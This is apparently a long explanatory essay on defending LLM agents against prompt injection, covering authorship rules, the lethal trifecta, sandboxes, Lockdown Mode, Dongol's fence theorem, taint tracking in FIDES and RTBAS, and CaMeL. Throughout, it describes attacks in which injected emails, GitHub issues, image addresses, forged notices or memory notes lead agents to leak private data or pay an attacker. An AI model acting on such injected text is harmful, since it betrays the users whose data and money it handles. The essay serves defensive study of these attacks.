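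*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *D*(*a*),

where *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* may perform action *a* under the organisation's existing access rules. The set must also be known and not empty.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Once the agent has read the report, it can change the record only if both Ava and Ben have permission to change it. This restriction applies whether or not the report contains an injection, so nobody has to detect one.

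Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why the model can't make this decision alone. The same sentence could come from an authorised colleague or an attacker. A fixed rule that uses only the words and the user's request has to treat both cases alike, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the colleague's. To tell them apart, the system needs a separate record of who wrote the sentence.

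The proof shows that the check allows only actions that every influencing author could have taken. It assumes that every action goes through the check, that the permissions are up to date, that the action that runs is the one the program checked, and that the authorship records are accurate. The last assumption is probably the hardest to meet. If Ava pastes a stranger's paragraph into a report, the system may list only Ava as the author.

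The rule can also be very restrictive. A stranger usually has no permissions inside a company's systems, so after reading a stranger's email the agent could not update any internal record. The agent can reduce this problem by finishing what Ava asked for before it opens anything from Ben. An attacker who already has permission for an action can still trick the agent into taking it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that agents stay useful under their rule. They also did not test the check on agents that take actions, because their AgentDojo runs only read data.

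### Two rules of thumb about combinations

Few developers have complete records of authorship, but they can list what an agent can do. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to an attacker. An agent that summarises an inbox and can send email has all three. Microsoft's Copilot also had all three when researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make the assistant leak files, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Willison says the only solution is to remove one of the three, and that blocking the ways to send data out usually affects the user least.

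Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. Willison (2025) says in *New prompt injection papers* that both the trifecta and Chrome's Rule of 2 inspired it. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human supervision may do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. The third covers damage as well as theft, so the rule applies to an agent that can delete files but can't send them anywhere.

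Both rules are quick to apply to a list of tools, but satisfying them doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that reads web pages and posts on a public forum may have no private data to leak, yet an injection could make it post scams. Designers can also easily overlook a way for data to leave. If a chat window loads images from addresses the model writes, the model can put a secret in an address, and the server's owner receives it when the image loads.

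### Taking powers away in products

Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, so they can reach the developer's files, passwords and cloud accounts. An operating-system sandbox limits every program the agent starts. For example, it might let those programs write only inside the project's folder and block their network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so a prompt injection that manipulates the model's output doesn't remove them.

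Developers often need to relax such limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that developers can give its coding assistant, Codex, network access to look up documentation. They can restrict that access to a list of domains and certain kinds of request, and the settings page shows a warning. Lists of allowed domains often failed in Content Security Policy and have a similar weakness here, because a site that hosts documentation may also accept uploads. A sandbox also can't determine whether the code the agent leaves in the project is safe, and the developer may later run that code outside the sandbox.

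Google uses a form of privilege separation in Chrome's browsing agent. A second model, the Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action that the main model proposes. It receives only a description of the action and never the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. However, the page can still influence which actions the main model proposes. The critic is also a model, so it can make mistakes about which actions to approve.

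OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes capabilities from ChatGPT without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts images from the web. It also limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, which ChatGPT can read without contacting the page's server. Opening a live page sends that server a request, and an attacker could get the model to put private data in the address.

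OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that injections can still reach the model through stored pages and uploaded files and make its answers wrong. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent all data leaks. In a company's workspace, for instance, the administrator decides which connected apps stay on, and if one of them can write where outsiders can read, an attacker can use it to leak data. The setting also doesn't affect Codex's network access.

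Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on an AI system to decide what to block, but he adds that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly stop a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Both can be right if determined attackers mostly target a small number of people. To use Lockdown Mode, those people have to give up agent mode, which rules out most of the situations where the protection would be useful.

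### A proof adapted from Spectre research

An agent can keep its privileges until it reads untrusted input, then lose them. Dongol proves that this prevents leaks under certain conditions, using relative security, a standard that researchers developed for speculative execution.

Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. The agent is relatively secure if injections let an attacker distinguish only private values that the attacker could also distinguish by writing to the reference agent. A stricter standard, requiring that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's data, would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, although the user wants it to share them.

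In simplified form, let *A*(*s*, *e*) be everything the attacker sees when the private data is *s* and the attacker sends email *e*, and let *R*(*s*, *e*) be the same for the reference agent. Relative security requires that whenever

*A*(*s*₁, *e*) ≠ *A*(*s*₂, *e*),

there is some email *e*′, possibly a different one, for which

*R*(*s*₁, *e*′) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *e*′).

Dongol's main example is an agent that summarises an email for a user called Alice. Its plan is to look up Alice's account number, read the email, and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. The attacker's email tells the model to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address, and the resulting request reveals the number to the attacker. The agent is therefore not relatively secure, because the reference agent never fetches anything and so no email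 can make it reveal the number.

Suppose the monitor keeps a list of the tools the agent may use and removes the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The model can still request the attacker's page, but the monitor blocks the request. The attacker sees nothing, whatever the account number is, and Alice still gets her summary.

Dongol calls this removal of tools a fence, after the barriers that stop speculation in processors. The fence theorem extends the result to every plan. If the first untrusted read removes every tool that an injection could call, and the agent never gets those tools back, the agent is relatively secure. The argument has three steps:

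1. The model can obey an injection only after untrusted text has entered its context.
2. The read that puts the text there also removes the tools, so the monitor refuses every injected call.
3. A refused call changes nothing that the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait while it happens and then take the same next step.

Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same visible messages. With help from Claude Code, Dongol wrote about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

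### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the plan is complete before the agent reads anything untrusted and an ordinary program carries it out. This excludes agents whose model chooses each tool call after seeing the last result. Each injection must also cause only single tool calls, and whether the model obeys at a given moment must not depend on the private data or the monitor's answers. A real injection could break this last condition by telling the model to act only if the account number starts with 4. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although the attacker would probably gain little beyond some control over timing, because the dangerous tools are already gone.

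The rest of the software must also send every tool call and every untrusted read through the monitor, and hide refusals from the attacker. Showing Alice the summary must not load an image from the attacker's site. The sources that the plan trusts must be out of the attacker's reach, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. The attacker may see the contents of messages and the order in which they arrive, but not their exact timing. A search engine run by the attacker is out of scope, because it could see private data in a query and choose its reply based on that data.

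Relative security can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent's job is to tell anyone who emails a guess whether it matches a secret code, and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The definition accepts this leak because the attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, even though a single guess reveals far less than the code itself. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's email can't depend on the secret. The fence satisfies this version too.

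The proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes Alice's summary false, or one that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything to the attacker.

### Late fences and loose approvals

An agent's privileges have to be restricted before it reads untrusted text. Suppose an agent reads an email containing malicious instructions, then looks up an account number, and only then loses its tool for sending messages. It can follow the instructions and send the number before it loses the tool. Removing the tool just before the lookup protects the account number, but the agent could still have sent anything it already had in memory, such as notes from an earlier session.

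A speculation barrier in a processor can go just before the instruction that leaks data, because speculation only runs code that already exists in the program. A prompt injection can add a new tool call at any point after the model reads it, so a barrier for an LLM agent has to come before the model reads the injected text.

An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new email. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can then follow instructions in that email. Dongol's solution is to return the tools only when the agent starts a new session, with nothing carried over from the earlier text.

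User approval lets an agent send a message after reading untrusted text, but the protection depends on what the user approves. Suppose Alice approves one use of the sending tool so that the agent can send her reply, and the agent has already read an email containing an instruction to send her private data to an attacker. If the model follows that instruction after Alice approves but before the agent sends the reply, the monitor allows the injected message because it doesn't check which message Alice approved. The attacker gets the data, and Alice's reply never goes out because the approval has been used up.

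If Alice approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks any other message. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against injections that try to send messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying them. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure timing. When the private data is identical to the reply, the injected message goes out one step early, so the attacker learns that they match.

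### When an agent has to act on what it reads

The main objection to all these designs is that they work best when an agent has little to do after reading. Alice's summariser loses nothing because its plan never fetches a page. If she had asked it to answer the email, blocking the sending tool would have stopped the answer too. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and also loses the tool. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses everything is relatively secure, so developers have to check separately that agents can still finish their tasks.

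Many tasks that seem to need both reading and acting can be split between separate components. When the agent replies to an email, an ordinary program can take the recipient's address from the header, so the model never chooses it. To arrange a meeting, the agent can offer eight free times and have the quarantined model return a number from one to eight. An attacker who controls that model could at worst pick the least convenient of eight acceptable times, but could do much more harm if the model returned free text.

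When the agent has to send free text, the user can approve the exact message, but this works only if the user reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and an agent that asks for approval fifty times a day will tire most people.

The objection holds for tasks in which the text itself has to determine the action. For example, a coding agent may have to read an error message, look up a fix and run the commands it finds. No one can write the plan before the agent reads the text, and a monitor that allows every action a legitimate text might require will also allow an attacker to trigger those actions. OpenSSH never had this problem, because the login protocol defined in advance every privileged operation the worker could need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of their six patterns, the dual-LLM pattern, to a software engineering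 agent.

For such tasks, separation can still reduce what an attacker gains. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project that contains no passwords, on a machine with no access to the company's other systems. A person can also review the agent's changes before they take effect, but has to notice anything harmful that an injection got the agent to write.

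## Does taint tracking protect LLM agents?

Alice's summariser loses its web tool as soon as it reads an email, even if nothing it does next depends on the email's content. Taint tracking is meant to be more selective, because the software checks data's labels only when the data reaches a sink. Programmers have tried this for half a century, and it often disappointed them for reasons that also apply to agents.

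### Labels in ordinary programs

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out the theory behind taint tracking. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a rule determines which classes information may flow into. In one of Denning's examples, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class "medical and financial", and the system may store it only in places cleared for both. In general, combined data goes into the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as the class of each source. Classes that always combine in this way form a lattice. This lets a system check one operation at a time, because if every step obeys the rule, so does the whole sequence.

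The programming language Perl has a simple form of taint tracking called taint mode. Perl marks data from outside the program as tainted, and stops the program if tainted data is about to affect something outside it. A script that pasted a file name supplied by a visitor into a shell command would halt before running the command. Perl's documentation strongly recommends taint mode for server programs.

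Ruby copied taint tracking from Perl, but its developers removed it in version 2.7, in 2019. In *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, Naruse argued that hardly anyone still used the feature, that it took a lot of work to maintain, and that it had itself caused several vulnerabilities. Another developer added that it slowed ordinary operations such as joining two strings, because both had to be checked for taint. In an earlier debate, Ruby's *Feature #5455*, a developer warned that anyone whose program relied on the safety levels built on taint would have to check that every third-party C extension respected them.

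Naruse's best evidence was a tiny web program built on Rack, a library that connects Ruby programs to web servers. The program tested whether the visitor's query string was marked as tainted, and it wasn't. Ruby's checks still worked, but they couldn't catch the input because Rack had never marked it.

### What a label can miss

Even a careful tracker can lose information that a program passes on without copying it. Suppose `secret` is a private number, either 0 or 1:

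```
copy = 0
if secret == 1:
    copy = 1
```

No line copies `secret` into `copy`, yet the two are equal at the end. A tracker that follows only copying and arithmetic would leave `copy` labelled public. Denning calls copying an explicit flow and this kind of leak an implicit flow. The leak happens even when the third line doesn't run, because a 0 in `copy` reveals that `secret` wasn't 1.

Fenton designed a machine, described in Denning's paper, that also labels the program's current position. While the machine is inside the `if`, anything it writes also takes the label of the condition. If `copy` is permanently public, the machine won't run the third line, and `copy` stays 0 whatever the secret is. A compiler can prevent the same leak before the program runs, when it can examine both branches. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described a check that could prove that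 public results didn't depend on confidential input, and that was simple enough for most compilers of the 1970s to include.

These stricter rules make labels spread. If a program tests a private setting near the start and does most of its work inside that branch, most of its data ends up labeled private, including results that reveal nothing sensitive. Speculative Taint Tracking avoids this problem in processors because a label expires once the original read is no longer speculative, but a label on a stranger's email has no such expiry because the email's source doesn't change.

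Many practical systems therefore track only explicit flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives TaintDroid as an example. TaintDroid tracked private data on smartphones in real time, and its designers accepted that an app could leak some of that data through the branches its code took.

### Two labels for every value

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, apply Denning's model to agents. Each value has an integrity label *i*, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label *R*, the set of people allowed to read it. When an agent combines two values, the result gets the label

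(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂),

where *i* is trusted only if *i*₁ and *i*₂ both are. A coarser version replaces the set of readers with "public" or "private", and private wins. Integrity labels can also be more detailed. They can list everyone who might have written the data, much like the sets of authors in Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule.

An ordinary program checks the labels before each tool call. It can require

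*i* = trusted

for actions with serious consequences, such as paying a bill. For a message to a set of people *S*, it can require

*S* ⊆ *R*,

so that everyone who receives the message already had permission to read what went into it. With only the second rule, an injected email could still make the agent send messages, but not to anyone who lacked access to their contents. With only the first, the agent could still leak data by mistake.

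The reader sets are useful even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, Alex asks an agent to reply to some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, its replies have the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send one to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would include him and the agent could send the reply.

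### One email taints everything

In a normal program, a tracker can determine that `total = a + b` depends only on `a` and `b`. A model computes each token from its whole context, and no one can reliably tell which parts influenced a particular tool call. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. If an agent reads fifty emails and one comes from a stranger, every tool call it makes afterwards is labeled untrusted.

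This is an extreme form of the old problem of spreading labels. When Costa and colleagues added the checks to an otherwise ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack.

### How FIDES keeps the context clean

Costa and colleagues' design, FIDES, tries to keep untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model can still read the trusted parts of a result. The dual-LLM pattern, by contrast, hides all outside content, even when reading it would not change the context's label.

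As in that pattern, the planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, or have an isolated model summarize it, without reading the value itself. A policy for sending messages might require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow the message to be untrusted.

None of this helps when the next step depends on what the text says. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES handles it like this:

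1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their contents.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether any of them proposes a meeting, and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is "true", the planner asks the isolated model to extract the details into a variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

Step 3 puts an untrusted value into the planner's context, but a very small one. FIDES adds the format of a value to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would reject untrusted text. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so the limit is one bit for true or false and about 1.6 bits for a choice among three tasks. An attacker who controls the isolated model can cause an unwanted event or fill in false details, but can't use a single "true"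 to make the planner open the user's bank account.

Ten true-or-false answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so a policy that allows each answer individually should probably also limit how many the planner can request.

Costa and colleagues prove that label checks of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy. Roughly, this means that if two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, and the agent takes the same steps on both, everything public comes out the same. The guarantee does not cover which steps the agent takes, so someone who can watch its tool calls may learn a little about the secrets from its choices, as in the three-line program. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

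### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 AgentDojo tasks in four simulated workplaces. These are the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, and the task columns show the percentage completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
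| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The zeros come from the checks, since FIDES let 21 attacks through without them. An attacker can't get past a label check by finding better wording, so the zeros are stronger evidence than a detector letting few of the same fixed attacks through. But they hold only if the labels are right, and Costa and colleagues based the labels on the benchmark's own attacks, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. They also counted an attack as harmless if it changed the agent's text without breaking the policy.

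With the checks on, FIDES completes more tasks than the ordinary agent, but still far fewer than the ordinary agent does without them. Averaged over the four workplaces, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with checks, recovering roughly a fifth of the loss.

Better models should recover more, because some failures happened when GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its overall lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 percentage points. Today's models are far stronger than either, but they won't help with tasks that the policy is supposed to block. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which an agent that may not act on untrusted instructions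 can't do. About 43% of the Slack and banking tasks depended on the data in some way, compared with 5% in the workspace suite.

The version tested also left out the limits on answer formats, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. So these figures don't measure the idea in FIDES that helps most with data-dependent tasks.

### Working out which text mattered

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with spreading labels differently, using a screener to estimate before each step which parts of the conversation the next tool call needs. It combines the labels of those parts, then blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one before the main model writes the call. If the combined label breaks the policy for that tool, RTBAS asks the user.

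One of the two screeners is a language model that reads the conversation and picks out the relevant parts. The other runs a small open model over the same text, measures the attention between its output and each part, and feeds those measurements to a classifier. The classifier was right 81% of the time in tests.

Security doesn't depend on the screener's accuracy. If the screener overlooks an email that the agent needs, RTBAS blanks out the email and the agent may fail at the task. If an attacker fools the screener into treating a malicious email as relevant, RTBAS labels the resulting call untrusted and asks the user about it. Either way, untrusted text can't influence a call that RTBAS treats as trusted.

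On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy, with less than a 2% loss in tasks completed under attack. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for FIDES, because FIDES blocked forbidden calls in its tests without asking anyone. Some tasks need a person's approval. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a web page that anyone could have written, so the agent asks before buying the desiccated coconut.

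### A public issue that asks for private data

In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. An attacker opens an issue, normally a bug report, in a company's public repository. The issue asks for information from the company's private repository, to be added as a comment. Alex, who works there and can read both repositories, asks an agent to deal with new issues. Microsoft's labels would change as follows:

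| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex gives the agent its task | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | None | The policy blocks the call |

The policy forbids the agent from posting to a public place when its context is both untrusted and private. This stops the agent from publishing private files even if the model has been completely fooled and the agent has already read them. Software can therefore check for the lethal trifecta while the agent runs, instead of treating it as a property of the agent's list of tools.

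The advantage of taint tracking over removing the comment tool altogether is that the agent can work unsupervised if it accesses only the public repository or only the private one. But this also means that text in an issue can still cause the agent to post something false or offensive, as long as nothing private has entered the context.

### From a paper to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES on 20 May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers label the data a tool returns and declare what each sensitive tool will accept. For instance, they can block a tool that writes files from running if the context contains untrusted data. By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and uses a second model without tools to summarise them. Developers can turn off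 the hiding and rely on the checks alone, which saves the cost of the second model and lets the main model read the original text.

In June, Microsoft described prototypes for existing tools. Its engineers worked with GitHub to extend the server that gives agents access to repositories, so that it labels the data it returns. They also added an experimental setting to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The setting keeps one label for the whole context and enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. A separate open-source gateway adds labels and policies to servers that don't provide their own. These prototypes all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Microsoft wants the standard to include labels.

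Neither announcement gives results from real use, so for evidence that the approach works there is still mainly the benchmark.

### Who supplies the labels?

Zhong and colleagues assume that developers will provide the labels and call this an open problem. Some labels are easy to infer. For example, an email can be labeled as readable by its sender and recipients, although Costa and colleagues point out that someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft suggests treating a tool's results as untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world, and as private if it requires a login.

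Such rules of thumb are often wrong in edge cases. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted, but a private repository can contain third-party code or an error log containing a stranger's text. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES had to change a user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction's description because it was untrusted, and the model decided based on the amount, which was labeled trusted. Costa and colleagues note correctly that this didn't break the policy, but whoever makes a payment chooses the amount and could use it to influence the model's decision.

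A missing label can do more harm than a wrong one. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and RTBAS makes the same assumption about unlabelled text. A developer who adds a web search tool and forgets to label its results switches off the protection without any warning. Ruby's taint feature failed this way with Rack. Perl instead treats everything from outside as tainted. Microsoft has asked developers whether untrusted should be the default. Experience with ordinary software suggests it should, even though new tools would then trigger many refusals until they were labelled.

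### When may a person override the policy?

Agent Framework can ask the user to approve a tool call that it would otherwise block. Microsoft hopes that labels will make these requests rare and more informative, because the dialog could show where untrusted data came from or who would newly gain access to private data. The current dialog is less detailed. It shows the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft admits that users may want a better explanation.

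Under one of Microsoft's example policies, an agent posting to a group chat has to ask the user first only if the context is untrusted and the post would give someone new access to the content. If the context is trusted, the agent may post even to people who couldn't previously read the content, on the assumption that the user meant it to. If the context is untrusted but every member of the chat already has access, the agent may also post without asking.

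Software can also override a label. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt injection detector finds nothing wrong with it, though they warn against diluting the guarantees this way. Their warning deserves more weight than the suggestion, because adaptive attacks usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and a single successful attack would remove the label that every later check relies on.

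*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes narrower exceptions. A trusted program can check a file path found in an error log and approve it for one field of one tool call. The log's contents still can't determine which tool runs or mark the change as reviewed. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, the system allowed no unauthorised action, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

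### Labels lost in summaries

Long-running agents eventually fill their context, so the software around the model replaces earlier messages with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all of which went back into the conversation as user messages. Text from a stranger's document could therefore reappear as if it came from the user, whose instructions the agent is meant to follow.

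One test of this danger used Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and works out which tool calls to permit. The user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, states a different account number and contains no instructions. The software then summarises the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Its policy never permitted that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words. An agent tested under policies based on the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

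Progent originally wrote one policy per session, which a later summary couldn't change. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 41 when each request got a new one. The weakness therefore comes from their change, though a useful long-running agent would probably need it.

The models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging injected instructions and poor at flagging false data. Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of skill can fix this from the text alone. Let *p*_L be the chance that a system accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*_A the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

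*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A describe the text the system might read in each case, and TV measures how far apart they are, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If an attacker copies the style of a genuine notice perfectly, the right-hand side is 0, and the system has to accept both or reject both equally often.

One remedy is to record who wrote what. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages when it arrives, and keeps those messages word for word when the conversation is summarized. The agent reads the summary, but Progent reads only the tagged messages. In 40 attacked test runs, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, when the Codex component that reviews risky actions began treating summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's.

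Progent doesn't use labels, but systems that do face the same problem. By Denning's rule, a summary should inherit the combined label of everything it summarises. This is safe, but after one untrusted email, the rest of the session stays untrusted however often the software summarises it. Microsoft is considering letting labels fade when the session is summarised. This is risky because, in the rent experiment, the attacker's account number usually survived the summary.

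Long-term memory makes the problem last longer. If an agent saves a note about the landlord's "new" account and opens it a month later, the note looks like the agent's own work. Fei and colleagues cite Louck's proof that no defence can reliably recover a note's origin later from its content or chain of sources, so the software has to record the origin when the agent saves the note. Santos-Grueiro's system keeps the untrusted label on anything the agent writes to memory and blocks actions based on data of unknown origin.

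Other tools can make data lose its original label in the same way. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send private messages and to read its sent messages, which a careless developer has labelled public. If the agent sends the user a message containing a secret and then reads it back, the secret is now labelled public.

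## Do capability designs protect LLM agents?

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler working as designed destroyed the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

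Hardy found no good way to repair the compiler. It could refuse to write customers' output in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler use either its own permissions or the customer's for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

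The trouble came from using a name, which identifies a file but doesn't show whose permission the program is using. A capability is a token that both identifies the file and carries the permission to use it. The customer opens the output file with their own permissions and passes the compiler a token for it, which the compiler uses to write the file. A customer who has no access to the billing file can't get a token for it to pass to the compiler. The compiler has its own token for the statistics file and none for the rest of SYSX.

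An agent that sends a document to an address it found in a stranger's text is in the same position as the compiler, because the address comes from the stranger but the permission to send comes from the user.

### Capabilities in ordinary systems

Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, in which programs reached everything through capabilities. A modern descendant is seL4, a very small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code matches a formal specification. A program running on seL4 can use memory, devices and other programs only through capabilities it holds. Most seL4 users make embedded and military systems and control all the software on the device.

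Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google introduced in 2010, adds capabilities to Unix. A Unix program that opens a file receives a file descriptor, a number it can use instead of the file's name. Capsicum lets the program limit the rights attached to each descriptor and then enter a mode in which the kernel refuses to open anything by name. FreeBSD includes Capsicum, and OpenSSH uses it there to confine its unprivileged worker. A Linux version never entered the main kernel.

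Old software is the main reason capabilities didn't spread further. Ordinary programs open files by name whenever they need them, and their libraries look up fonts, settings and network addresses without the programmer noticing. To use Capsicum, a developer has to find everything the program opens this way and either open it in advance or get it from a helper process. CHERI avoids part of this work by turning the pointers in existing C code into capabilities. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Agents need less conversion, since most of their tools are new and a single program usually makes all the tool calls.

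### CaMeL fixes the program before reading anything

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is a design that Google DeepMind published in March 2025. Its ten designers include Christoph Kern, who led Google's work on safe interfaces such as `TrustedSqlString`. Kern also co-wrote Google's framework for securing agents, the subject of Willison's *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025).

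CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, and the program calls the isolated model whenever it needs to extract a value from outside text (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

The interpreter also keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Each tool has a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

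Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's title. The privileged model might write this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_isolated("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_isolated("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
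send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

With honest notes, the request runs as follows:

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and records where they came from.
2. The isolated model returns a title and an address, and the interpreter records that both came from the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the document and takes its permitted readers from the file's sharing settings, which list the user and Bob.
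4. Before sending, the interpreter runs the email policy. In this example, the policy requires every recipient to be among the attachment's permitted readers. Bob is, so the email goes out.

Now suppose that an attacker can add a line to the notes:

| What the added line claims or orders | What changes in the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant must delete the user's files | Nothing, because no step deletes files | Bob gets the right document |
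| Bob has a new address, which belongs to the attacker | `address` | The policy blocks the email |
| Bob asked for the salary list, which he may not read | `document` | The policy blocks the email |
| Bob asked for last year's plan, which he may read | `document` | Bob gets the wrong document |

The dual-LLM pattern alone would stop only the first of these. CaMeL doesn't stop the last one either, though the attacker gains little from it. The policy would also block the legitimate request if nobody had yet shared the document with Bob. CaMeL can then ask the user, who has to check whether the address is really Bob's.

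The privileged model needs to be good at planning, but the isolated model has easier tasks, such as extracting an address. The isolated model can therefore be a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model then never receives the notes or the document.

### Labels under another name

CaMeL calls its records capabilities, but they work differently from Hardy's tokens. A token gives its holder the power to do something, while the record attached to Bob's address only describes where the address came from and who may read it. The labels in Microsoft's FIDES contain the same kind of information.

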